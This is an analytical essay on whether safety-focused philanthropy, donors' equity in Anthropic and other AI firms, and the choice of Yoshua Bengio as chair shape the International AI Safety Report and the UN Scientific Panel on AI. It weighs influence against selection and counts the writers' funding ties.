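For the two international assessments, the timing of the funding matters as much as the amount. Britain chose Bengio as chair in 2023, when Weiss-Blatt's count stood at half a billion dollars. Candidates for the UN Panel applied in autumn 2025, before the large expansion of 2026. Earning a doctorate takes several years, and building a reputation usually takes longer. Only the smaller, older sums could therefore have shaped the present panels, and citing $2.879 billion as an influence on them exaggerates the case. The new money will matter more for the people who write the assessments around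 2030.

Comparisons with other spending are rough. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, less than Coefficient Giving committed in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* promised at least $1 billion over a year, but this covers disease research and jobs as well as "AI resilience". Spending on a company's own safety team is even harder to estimate, because the team shares staff and computers with the rest of the company. Philanthropy was clearly a major funder of independent work on catastrophic risk, though it was tiny beside the industry itself. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* noted that Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in early 2026, which is about ten times Weiss-Blatt's total.

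### Influence and selection

Money could fill a field with worried people in two ways. It could change what people conclude (influence), or it could go to people who were already worried, because they seek it and funders choose them (selection).

Critics usually assert that donors have influence. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a liberal German political foundation, argues that the debate about existential risk "did not arise organically" and that Moskovitz, Tallinn and others changed the research agenda, public discussion and political decisions. Donors can change a research agenda, however, without changing any researcher's opinion.

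Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and 20 of them think AI catastrophe should be a top priority. A donor pays for 40 new posts and fills them all with people who already hold this view. Now 60 out of 140 researchers hold it, or 43% instead of 20%. A panel of 30 drawn at random would have about 13 such members instead of 6, although nobody has changed their mind. The numbers would be the same if the donor had instead hired 40 people with no opinion and all of them had come to share the donor's view.

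Those 40 recruits might have come to agree because their salaries depended on it, which would be a reason to distrust them. Or they might have studied the subject, as any expert does, and found the evidence alarming.

What a panel should do depends on whether funding puts pressure on researchers or selects those who already share the funder's views. If the pressure comes from salaries, longer grants with no conditions would help, and so would telling readers who paid. If the cause is selection, disclosing the grants adds little to what readers could learn from the researchers' earlier publications, and the panel would do better to look for competent people who came to the subject by another route.

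Some evidence suggests that funders select people who are already concerned about catastrophic risks. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, noted that many of the people behind concrete progress on worst-case risks had been influenced by writings on AI risk years earlier. He was speaking for a funder and had some reason to prefer this account, but it is consistent with a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said its fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks.

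Other evidence shows money drawing new people into the field. Tsimerman's institute is meant to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and career-change grants make sense only if some suitable people work in other fields. These grants affect what people study, but the grant announcements do not show whether they also affect what people conclude.

Researchers could get better data by comparing what grantees wrote about AI risk before and after their first grant. A large shift soon after the grant would suggest influence, particularly if the views of people without grants had not shifted in the same period. That comparison group is essential because AI has changed so much since 2022 that many people without grants have changed their minds.

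A stronger test would compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. Coefficient Giving says it turns down many proposals, even good ones, so some applicants must have fallen just short. The two groups probably started with similar abilities and opinions. If the funded group later rated catastrophe as much more likely than the rejected group did, the money or the work it paid for would probably be the cause. If the two groups still held similar views, selection would explain most of the pattern. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Coefficient Giving has the records needed for one, and if it is confident of the result, it would benefit from letting outsiders use them.

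Until then, the safest conclusion is that selection explains a good deal and that the size of any influence is unknown. The panels could still be skewed, since selection alone can make a field's membership lopsided.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

Several donors also own part of the companies that the panels write about. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, and Macroscopic Ventures took part in two of its first funding rounds. Kevin Bass (2026), a critic of the company, wrote on X that Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic had risen from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. The figures are his own, but if they are even roughly right, the stake is worth more than twice all the AI safety funding in Weiss-Blatt's count.

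Anthropic's listing in November 2026 has made such holdings easier to sell and brought new donors. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading. If the pledge means 5% of the whole company, it was worth nearly $90 billion at that price. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety.

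Before the listing, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, had projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. Austin Chen (2026) raised the same worry from inside the movement in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. He suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed to AI, and asked what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. One person he consulted suggested that the loss might not matter much, because there would be less need for the money if AI had stalled.

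Donors with Anthropic shares have a financial reason to want mild assessments, because a report that led governments to halt the training of powerful models would probably cut the value of those shares. On this reasoning, the donors' financial interest conflicts with their warnings, and a grantee who wanted to please them as investors would play down the danger.

Other critics think the stake encourages alarm. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that cigarette makers in the 1950s met inconvenient science by calling for more research, whereas AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks. The New Republic argues that alarm also helps AI companies commercially, and points out that Anthropic raised its $30 billion just 17 days after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI. The timing is weak evidence,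 because investors were eager to buy into AI companies anyway and a round of that size takes longer than 17 days to arrange.

The stake could give its holder a reason to want stronger or weaker warnings, depending on the policy they lead to. A halt would hurt Anthropic. The licences that Raji feared might help it. So might greater public respect for the power of its products, if no regulation followed. Neither assessment recommends a policy, so a shareholder could not easily tell which wording would be most profitable.

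Bass claims both that the outside tester METR cannot risk damaging Anthropic, because its funders depend on Anthropic shares, and that the same money pays for ever louder warnings about AI. Both could be true only if the warnings do Anthropic no serious harm. He also describes METR as being on Anthropic's payroll, which goes further than his evidence, because a grant from an Anthropic shareholder is not a payment from Anthropic. To show that METR depends on these funders, he would need to establish how much of its budget comes from them and what it could do without that money.

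SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, tests the idea more directly. An early Anthropic investor funds it and an Anthropic employee has advised on its methods, yet it has downgraded the company. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* accepts that the ratings do not look friendly but still objects to the arrangement, because a drug evaluator in the same position would have to disclose it. The objection is reasonable as a point about disclosure rules, but the downgrades count against the simplest version of the charge, that funding leads to favourable ratings.

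Some donors have promised not to keep the profits. Moskovitz has promised to give away any return on Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving has pledged future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a malaria charity (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Donors who make such pledges still have an interest in a high share price, because it means more money for charity. Tallinn has said that criticism of him for investing in a technology he fears is fair in one respect, but he denies that AI would have developed much more slowly without his money.

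### The Byline Times investigation

The British newspaper Byline Times criticised the UN Panel on similar grounds on 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel released its first brief. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Nafeez Ahmed, 2026) reported that the supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

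The description of the donors would fit Moskovitz and Tallinn. Some of the same donors have also supported LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded. Such connections link a panel member to a company only through a donor. A professor whose institute once had a grant from a foundation with Anthropic shares has much less to gain from the company's success than one who owns the shares. The strength of the charge therefore depends on how many members have such ties, how large and recent the grants are, and whether those members worked on the passages about the two companies.

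The UN's acknowledgement matters because its July press release had described the members as independent of any company or institution. But acknowledging that members have conflicts does not mean accepting that any finding was wrong. Tech Policy Press had already complained in July that the preliminary report did not explain how the Panel discloses and manages its members' interests. Readers who lack that information tend to learn about ties from journalists, and the ties then look worse than they might have in a public register.

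It is also unclear what bias these ties should produce. The Panel's first brief was about a failure at OpenAI, which does not fit well with the idea that the donors' shares make the Panel gentle with AI companies. Ten days before the investigation, Ahmed (2026) had proposed a different theory in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, that AI companies use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. If so, an alarming brief would also serve the companies. But if both mild and alarming briefs count as signs of the donors' influence, a brief's tone cannot be used to test for that influence. A fairer test would be whether the Panel overstates the dangers of models that are freely available or made by small companies.

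### How funders and grantees reply

Grantees mostly say that funders do not decide what they write. Zach Graves, president of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank funded by many philanthropies, said that its work helps funders shape their thinking about AI, "not the other way around". He added that no single funder provides more than 10% of the foundation's revenue, according to The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality*.

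The second statement is more useful than the first because outsiders can check it and it bears on how freely the think tank could act. An organisation that loses a tenth of its income can usually carry on. The Center for AI Safety was in a weaker position in 2022 and 2023, when nearly half of its operating revenue came from Open Philanthropy. That dependence does not mean the center wrote what the donor wanted, and the September essay by its director, Hendrycks, probably pleased few effective altruists.

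Coefficient Giving points to the lack of other funders. It credits Muehlhauser and two colleagues with working on these problems for many years, "well before the rest of the world caught up". If few others would pay for the work, anyone who did it would be likely to have a tie to this donor, so the tie is weak evidence of their character or loyalty. But scarcity also makes dependence worse, because a researcher with only one possible funder has to be more careful not to annoy it than a researcher with five.

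That dependence may now be weakening. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which gives experienced researchers more freedom to choose an employer. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the organisation took its new name partly because it increasingly manages money for several donors. Governments also pay for more of the research, sometimes jointly with other funders. The UK's Alignment Project, for instance, combines money from governments, companies, venture capital and philanthropy.

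More donors will not necessarily bring more variety. Coefficient Giving is expanding organisations now partly so that they can use the large increase in funding it expects from other donors. New donors who know little about the field will probably start with groups that already have staff, publications and a good reputation. If so, the grantmakers who chose those groups will keep influencing who becomes an expert, even when other donors provide the money.

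## How the chair is chosen and what a chair can decide

Donors helped decide who became an expert on catastrophic risk, but they had no formal say in who chaired the two assessments. The British government picked Yoshua Bengio to chair the Safety Report, and the members of the UN Panel elected him and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The chair's powers are very different in the two assessments.

### Britain's choice

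Britain announced Bengio's appointment as chair on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. In its statement, the UK government said that the countries present had agreed to support a report, while Britain, as host, had commissioned Bengio to chair it. According to a UK government policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned him. In a press release of the same day, however, the government said that countries "have agreed" that he would lead the work. Both accounts can be true if Britain chose him and the other governments accepted the choice.

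Six days later Matt Clifford, who had been the prime minister's representative for the summit, told MPs that it was an achievement for the UK "to persuade" Bengio to take the job (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). His remark suggests that officials approached Bengio rather than choosing him from a list of applicants. When describing the appointment, neither Clifford nor the announcements mentioned an open call or another candidate, though officials may have considered other people privately.

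The report had to be ready for the next summit, about six months away, and a competition to choose the chair could have used up much of that time. Clifford also expected far more powerful models in 2024. But a government that picks a chair without a competition usually knows his views, and Bengio had signed the March open letter calling for a pause. The government also had its own priorities. Clifford said the summit mattered most because it put AI safety on the international agenda. If Britain looked for someone who shared its concern, its choice could have tilted the report without any donor's involvement.

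Other governments later had a clearer say in choosing the chair. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government's web page for the first full edition, Britain agreed with the participating countries that Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025. By then their nominees had commented on his drafts for a year, so these governments were familiar with his work as chair when they agreed.

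### The UN election

Under the first draft of the UN Panel's rules, which the business organisation ICC (2025) quoted in its comments, the Secretary-General would similarly have appointed the two chairs. By June 2025, a revised draft from the United Nations (2025) let the Panel's members choose them, and the General Assembly kept this in its August resolution. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, so only members from developed countries, at most about half of the Panel, could have competed with Bengio for his place.

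The members voted at their first meeting, within weeks of their appointment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the result in its FAQ, but not the vote count or the names of any other candidates. Ressa later described the members as people who had never worked together. But at least two, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, had a connection with Bengio. They were Senior Advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, whose rules let Bengio, as its chair, appoint such advisers. Most of the others probably knew him mainly by reputation, and among people who barely knew each other, a Turing Award winner and a Nobel laureate had an obvious advantage.

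Still, the people who voted had mixed backgrounds. *Panel Members*, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, along with specialists in children's rights, digital health and space radiation. Few have any obvious link to research on catastrophic risk. Their vote shows that a varied group found Bengio acceptable, which Britain's decision in 2023 could not have shown. It is weaker evidence that they agreed with him on the risks, since they could have chosen him for his fame or his experience running a similar report.

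### What each chair can decide

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the Safety Report's procedures. The chair makes the final decision on the scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording. When the governments' nominees disagree about a draft, the chair and the secretariat look for a consensus, and if there is none, the chair decides. Nominees who still object to the near-final text can ask for a footnote or appendix recording their view, but the rules don't give the writers this option.

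The UN co-chairs have much less formal power.

| Power | Chair of the Safety Report | Co-chairs of the UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the writers | Appoints the writing group and senior advisers, with advice from the secretariat | None: the General Assembly appoints the members, who are the authors |
| Setting the scope | Final decision | Shared with the other members, within the Assembly's broad remit |
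| Settling disputes over text | Final decision, with a right of dissent for governments' nominees | None in the resolution |
| Responsibility for the result | "Ultimate responsibility" | Shared with the other members |
| Running meetings | Chairs the meetings of governments' nominees | Jointly facilitate the Panel's meetings |
| Speaking in public | No written rule; Bengio signs a foreword and gives interviews | Jointly answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year, and have presented the findings to the press |

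A chair's power to choose writers probably matters more than the power to overrule them. Writers decide which of thousands of papers to cite and how much space to give each risk. Most of those decisions are never disputed, and a chair who has picked writers with similar judgement will seldom need to overrule them.

The chair's control of the scope matters almost as much. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy and other subjects. Under the 2024 rules, Bengio could have made or blocked that decision alone, although he may well have been following the advice he got in consultation.

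Strictly speaking, these rules cover only the interim and full versions of the first report, and they call for a review before any later one. The UK government last updated its notice about the rules in July 2025, while the writers were preparing the second edition, and the notice lists no new version of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) repeat in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the chair has ultimate responsibility. But they also say that the writing team, under his leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, and that the text does not necessarily represent his views.

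Discretion over the report is hardly joint if the chair often uses his final say. A count of the times he overruled his writers or the governments' nominees would help show how much of the report is his, but neither he nor the secretariat appears to have published one.

At the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the uncertainty is instead about what happens when members cannot agree. The resolution does not say, and Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the Panel's preliminary report does not explain it either. The report does say that the Panel had full discretion over the content and that the co-chairs "facilitated" its meetings. Three editors from the United Nations University helped draft it, and they answered to the whole Panel on matters of substance.

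Without such a rule, the co-chairs may have more influence than their formal powers suggest. Whoever runs a meeting can decide when a discussion is over and whether the room has agreed. This power matters most when time is short, and Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. Mila says its founder "led the effort" alongside her. An institute has reason to emphasize its founder's role, so this is weak evidence that he controlled the text.

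### The case against Bengio

Bengio had taken a public side on catastrophic risk before Britain appointed him, and he has continued to argue about it since. After the interim report came out in May 2024, he summarised it on his personal blog, where his next post was "Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously". The Safety Report's rules don't bar a chair from publishing such essays, but they require him to present disagreements among experts objectively, and the one over catastrophic risk is among the largest.

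In June 2025 he also launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he is now its co-president. It started with about $30 million. Its first donors included Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, so the chair of the Safety Report has a tie to each of the three funders at the centre of this dispute. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was also among the first donors. The report's 2026 edition lists LawZero beside his name but does not name its funders.

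LawZero's purpose is a more serious problem than its donors. The organisation makes sense only if the AI agents that companies are building now could become dangerous. If the Safety Report or the UN Panel concluded that loss of control was far-fetched, LawZero would find it harder to raise money and recruit staff. Bengio would therefore have a stake in their conclusions even if governments provided all of LawZero's funding.

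A small example came up at the UN briefing on 1 July 2026. When a reporter asked what would improve the evidence on AI's effects, Bengio said that the report highlighted the need for more investment in research outside the leading companies, at universities and other independent organisations, according to the United Nations transcript. Many scientists with no stake would say the same, and they would probably be right. But LawZero and Mila are such organisations, and he did not mention that in his answer.

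Critics can also object that Bengio plays several roles at once. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the second edition, he spoke partly as chair and partly as a researcher. As a researcher, he said that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest, and compared it with the management of nuclear risks. The interviewer marked the change of role, but a minister who reads a quotation from the interview elsewhere may not know which role Bengio was speaking in.

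At the July briefing, he gave a good argument for keeping the roles apart. Truth and preferences are different things, he said, and mixing them distorts the truth. That is why the Panel assesses evidence and leaves policy to governments. Yet earlier in the same answer he said that he and Ressa were active in policy discussions outside the UN, as many climate scientists are. The UN can separate the two tasks by giving them to different bodies, but it is harder to see how one person can separate them, especially when judging how seriously to take ambiguous evidence.

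The last objection is that he leads both assessments. Two reports that agree should reassure a government more than one report does, but only if they could have disagreed. If each report had a one in ten chance of badly misjudging a risk, both would be wrong one time in a hundred if their errors were independent, but one time in ten if one person's judgement decided both. The real figure must lie between these two, because dozens of other people work on each report and most of them work on only one.

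The texts show traces of the overlap. The 2026 Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose badly if they act early and may act too late if they wait. The UN Panel used the same phrase five months later. Bengio may not have supplied it, since any member could have read the Safety Report. But a government that finds the idea in both documents should not count it as two independent findings.

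Tucker and colleagues made a related complaint about the UN Panel, arguing that it gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this mirrors the research agendas of "some of the Panel's most prominent members". They named nobody, though Bengio is an obvious candidate, and said they did not doubt anyone's integrity. They objected that the Panel had not explained how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether it put frontier risks first on their merits or because of who its members were.

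### The case for him

Bengio had worked in the field for decades before 2023, when he began warning the public about catastrophe. LawZero and its donors came two years later. This timing suggests that donors did not make him prominent. Their money also cannot have caused the views he already held, though it may now make those views harder to abandon.

He also had reason to resist this conclusion, since saying that his own field may be dangerous casts doubt on the value of his life's work. His change of mind is therefore better evidence than the same opinion from someone who entered the field because they already held it. But it is still one person's judgement, and other researchers with similar careers were less alarmed by the same systems.

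His scientific standing is not in question, and the UN calls him the world's most cited computer scientist. A chair with that record can recruit good people and persuade governments to read the result, which is presumably why Clifford was pleased to get him. The record does not make him an authority on biological weapons, labour markets or the likelihood of a loss of control. No one has a long record of successful predictions about loss of control, so requiring one would have ruled out every candidate.

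At the UN, he co-chairs the Panel with Ressa, a journalist who has spent a decade on disinformation. At the July briefing she talked at length about facts, democracy and the concentration of power, and argued that governments should regulate the systems that manipulate people instead of policing individual posts. Her presence weakens the charge that the Panel's leadership cares only about rogue AI.

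Ressa does less to answer the charge that the Panel is too pessimistic, since both co-chairs have stressed the risks of AI. In the press release for the preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, and Ressa said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high.

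### Does a chair speak for the panel?

On 21 September 2026, the day the UN Panel published its brief on loss of control, several of its members appeared at an event in New York. A reporter from the news agency AFP asked about recent warnings from people who had left AI companies. Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, had said developers believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A research engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July had said it might already be too late to prevent that.

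Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and what they do not. Ressa said people had long talked about AI risk as if either everyone was going to die or it hardly mattered, and that the truth was more nuanced. Bengio also called for restraint, saying the trouble with shouting is that others can shout too. He distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. New Vision published AFP's story as *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026).

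On the question of former company employees, Bengio's answer was close to Barral's. The members were not rebelling against an alarmist chair, though the headline could give that impression. Bengio and Barral may have had different reasons for their answers. Barral's employer benefits if the public stays calm, and one of the warnings came from its former engineer. Bengio wanted governments to discuss how severe the risks are, and he seems to have thought that shouting would make this harder.

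Wright (2026) appeared the same day under a nearly opposite headline, *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, and presented the brief as a sign that people hardly understood how to control AI. The word "unraveling" came from the Panel's own press release, which said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The Panel was therefore reported both as a source of alarm and as a critic of alarm, and each story was accurate about the part it covered.

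In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quoted Bengio as saying that the three conditions for loss of control had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. It also quoted another member, Qinghua Lu, who said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had already learned to manage high-risk systems, but that their methods might not be enough. Although Bengio emphasized the danger and Lu emphasized managing it, both views were compatible with the brief, which did not predict a severe loss of control.

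A chair's remarks are therefore a poor guide to what the panel's 40 members think. The agreed text is a better one, though a broad consensus does not commit any member to every point. The co-chairs sometimes distinguished their own views from the panel's. At the July briefing, when a reporter asked what would happen if governments ignored the findings, Ressa said she was not speaking as a panel chair before suggesting that citizens could press governments to act.

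But the co-chairs can also add to the text without contradicting it. Ressa told the July briefing that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards the centre, and the most contested claims need the most evidence. If she is right, the need for agreement limits how far a worried chair can pull the text. She was also telling reporters that the members were more worried than their report suggested, which nobody outside the Panel can check. Some members may have thought the agreed text already went too far. They were free to say so in interviews, which the Panel offered, and it expected more than 30 members in Geneva the following week. But the Secretary-General's briefing had room for only two speakers.

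## Who writes and reviews the reports

Bengio has the final say on the Safety Report, but 33 other people wrote the 2026 edition under him. Many more commented on drafts but had no power to change them. The UN Panel's 40 members write its reports themselves.

### Writers and commenters

Bengio and colleagues name the contributors to the 2026 edition and sort them into layers.

| Layer below the chair | Number | Part in the text |
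|---|---|---|
| Lead writers | 2 | Draft, and lead the team |
| Chapter leads | 3 | Draft, and lead the team |
| Core writers | 4 | Draft |
| Writing group | 24 | Draft |
| Senior advisers | 24 | Comment |
| Government nominees | Over 30 | Comment |
| Outside reviewers | 30 civil society groups, 18 companies and 71 individuals | Comment |

Outside specialists read the early drafts. The senior advisers, government nominees, companies and civil society groups then read a combined draft. The writers and the chair consider the comments and use them "where appropriate". Reviewers outnumber writers by about five to one, but a reviewer who finds a passage alarmist or too complacent can only try to persuade the people who wrote it.

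Much of the report's international character comes from the nominees, who do not write it. They come from every inhabited continent, while nearly all the writers work in Europe or North America.

In July 2025, the panel of nominees advising Bengio had 33 seats, one of them held by a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. Seven months later, the 2026 edition did not list the United States among the countries with nominees, and it gave no reason. US officials now attack AI safety advocates, but if the United States had withdrawn, its government had nobody on the panel to object to the report's tone, as Ireland's nominee did in 2024.

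Five of the 30 civil society groups that reviewed the report also employ one of its writers: the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Alan Turing Institute, SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Colleagues can be tough critics, but the 30 groups amount to fewer than 30 separate checks on the writers.

### Where the writers work

Eighteen of the 33 writers work at universities or academic research institutes. Ten work at organisations that specialise in AI safety, forecasting or long-term risk. Forethought, which studies how society could handle a transition to much more capable AI, employs two of the ten. Epoch AI, SaferAI, Apollo Research, Telic Research, Concordia AI, the KIRA Center, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience employ one each. The remaining five are two independent researchers and one person each from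 the think tank Demos, the Carnegie Endowment and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research for the British government.

Sorting people by employer is crude. A professor who works full time on catastrophic risk counts as an academic. Sam Manning counts as a specialist because he works at GovAI, although he mostly studies AI's effects on jobs.

The specialists are slightly less common in the senior drafting roles than in the rest of the writing team. They make up two of the nine lead writers, chapter leads and core writers, and eight of the 24 members of the writing group. One more specialist among the nine would have erased the difference. The contributor list does not show who drafted which section. If specialists wrote most of the eight pages on loss of control, they had more influence there than their share of ten in 33 suggests.

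### Who funds their employers

A writer's ties depend on who funds their employer, not on what the employer specialises in. On a narrow count, a writer has a tie if their employer has a published grant from Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn or the Future of Life Institute, or from a fund that one of them supports. Three writers clearly meet this test.

Anson Ho's employer, Epoch AI, has the strongest tie. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records a two-year, $4.1 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in February 2025, so the money covered the months when the team wrote the 2026 edition. Open Philanthropy also lists just under $3 million for GovAI, Manning's employer.

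Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and employs Charlotte Stix, received a grant from the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that 11 projects shared more than $5 million, an average of about half a million dollars each. The fund's backers include both Tallinn and AI companies, so the grant links Apollo to the industry as well as to a safety donor.

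A broad count includes anyone with a published tie to these donors, to other funders of AI safety work or to an advocacy group. It therefore includes both of Forethought's writers, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reports that Coefficient Giving and Longview evaluated and endorsed the organisation and recommend it to donors in their networks. Forethought was then seeking $2.4 million to cover its basic budget to June 2027. For an organisation of that size, such a recommendation could matter as much as a grant.

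SaferAI employs Malcolm Murray, one of the three chapter leads, and its funding is harder to trace. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, says SaferAI cannot publish a full list of its funders, but describes them as coming from "the wider AI safety space". One known funder is Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher who gave SaferAI about a quarter of the money he had to distribute through Manifund. Gleave and SaferAI's director, Siméon Campos, were both informal reviewers of the 2026 edition, and SaferAI was one of its civil society reviewers. None of this is improper, but it gives one small organisation three roles in the Safety Report.

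The KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, employs the core writer Philip Fox. It has to name its large donors because it lobbies the German government. KIRA's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), shows between €170,000 and €180,000 in gifts in 2025. About two-thirds came from the GTR Foundation, and the other large gifts were from the private donor Reinhard Wiesemann and the Mercator foundation. The GTR Foundation is probably the Global Technology Risk Foundation, which funds work on auditing language models and governing AI, according to the grant-search site Granted AI. KIRA therefore seems to depend on a donor interested in AI risk, though not on any of the three donors at the centre of the dispute.

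KIRA's lobbying is a separate tie. It has pressed for binding rules on general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act and for a German AI security institute. The June 2026 entry lists three people who lobby for KIRA, all of whom contributed to the 2026 Safety Report. Fox was a core writer, Anton Leicht was an informal reviewer, and KIRA's director, Daniel Privitera, was special adviser to Bengio during the planning phase. But the previous entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) from that December, lists only Privitera and Leicht, so Fox may have started lobbying after he had finished most of his work on the report.

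One academic, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University, also has a personal tie to a donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Kasirzadeh among the people who evaluated grant applications for Tallinn. Kasirzadeh worked on the round's Fairness Track, and critics accuse such donors of neglecting fairness.

The narrow count is three of 33, or 9%, and the broad count is eight, or about a quarter. Both are minimums. They leave out the three writers from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Concordia AI and Telic Research, some of which may well have relevant funding. Open Philanthropy also lists $5.4 million for the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford, and two other writers, Ben Bucknall and Patricia Paskov, give Oxford as their employer without naming a department. Adding all five would bring the broad count to 13, or about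 two in five. The contributor list omits fellowships and past jobs, which could raise the count further.

All three writers in the narrow count are in the writing group, so none of the nine people in senior drafting roles has a confirmed tie of this kind. Some of the nine could still have unconfirmed ties. For example, the lead writer Stephen Clare is listed as "Independent", which doesn't show who paid for his time.

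A broad count of funding ties can include people whose work has nothing to do with AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $30,000 from Tallinn and Moskovitz for a 2026 conference on applied category theory, a branch of mathematics. A mathematician whose travel the grant paid for would have a tie to two of the best-known donors in this dispute, even if they had never thought about AI risk. A still broader count, in which a grant to one laboratory counted as a tie for everyone at the same university, would make even less sense.

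Whether these figures are high depends on how common such ties are among people qualified to write the report.

### The senior advisers

By listed employer, none of the 24 senior advisers works at an organisation that specialises in catastrophic risk. Twenty work at universities or academic institutes, and the other four are at the Carnegie Endowment, the engineering association IEEE, the AI Collaborative and Responsible AI UK. At least one, Stuart Russell, has a tie on the broad count, because he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with a grant of about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy.

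Their public positions also vary. Russell has warned that AI could threaten human survival, as has Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio. Alondra Nelson led the White House office that produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with discrimination and privacy. The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that the economic gains from current AI will be modest. From this list alone, it would be hard to accuse the report of drawing on a single school of thought.

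The people who write the report have more ties to catastrophic-risk advocacy and philanthropy than the advisers, who only comment on it. Critics who point to the writers and defenders who point to the advisers can both describe the report accurately, but the writers' ties should count for more because they decide what to do with the advice.

### How the UN chose 40 people

The UN began selecting members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with an open call, which ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It received more than 2,600 applications, and about one applicant in 65 succeeded. According to the panel's FAQ, the assessors looked for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields. The final choice also had to balance disciplines, regions, men and women, and developing and developed countries, and it considered government nominations. No more than two members could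 have the same nationality. The FAQ does not name the assessors or explain how they weighed expertise against balance.

Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to two, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but feared a conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The panel's only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Digital Watch mentions no delegation that complained about effective altruism or safety donors.

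The limits on nationality make it hard for any one research community to dominate. Much of the work on catastrophic risk takes place in a few cities in Britain and the United States, and a panel with members from 37 countries cannot take many people from any one country. The government nominees who comment on the Safety Report are similarly spread across countries, but its writers have no nationality limit.

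According to the biographies that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published, most of its members are academics, in subjects from linguistics to the philosophy of technology, and eight have posts at companies. Only Bengio, through LawZero, works at an organisation that specialises in AI safety.

| | Safety Report writers | Safety Report senior advisers | UN Panel members |
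|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 24 | 40 |
| At organisations specialising in AI safety, forecasting or long-term risk | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Narrow count of ties | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Broad count of ties | At least 8 | At least 1 | At least 1 |

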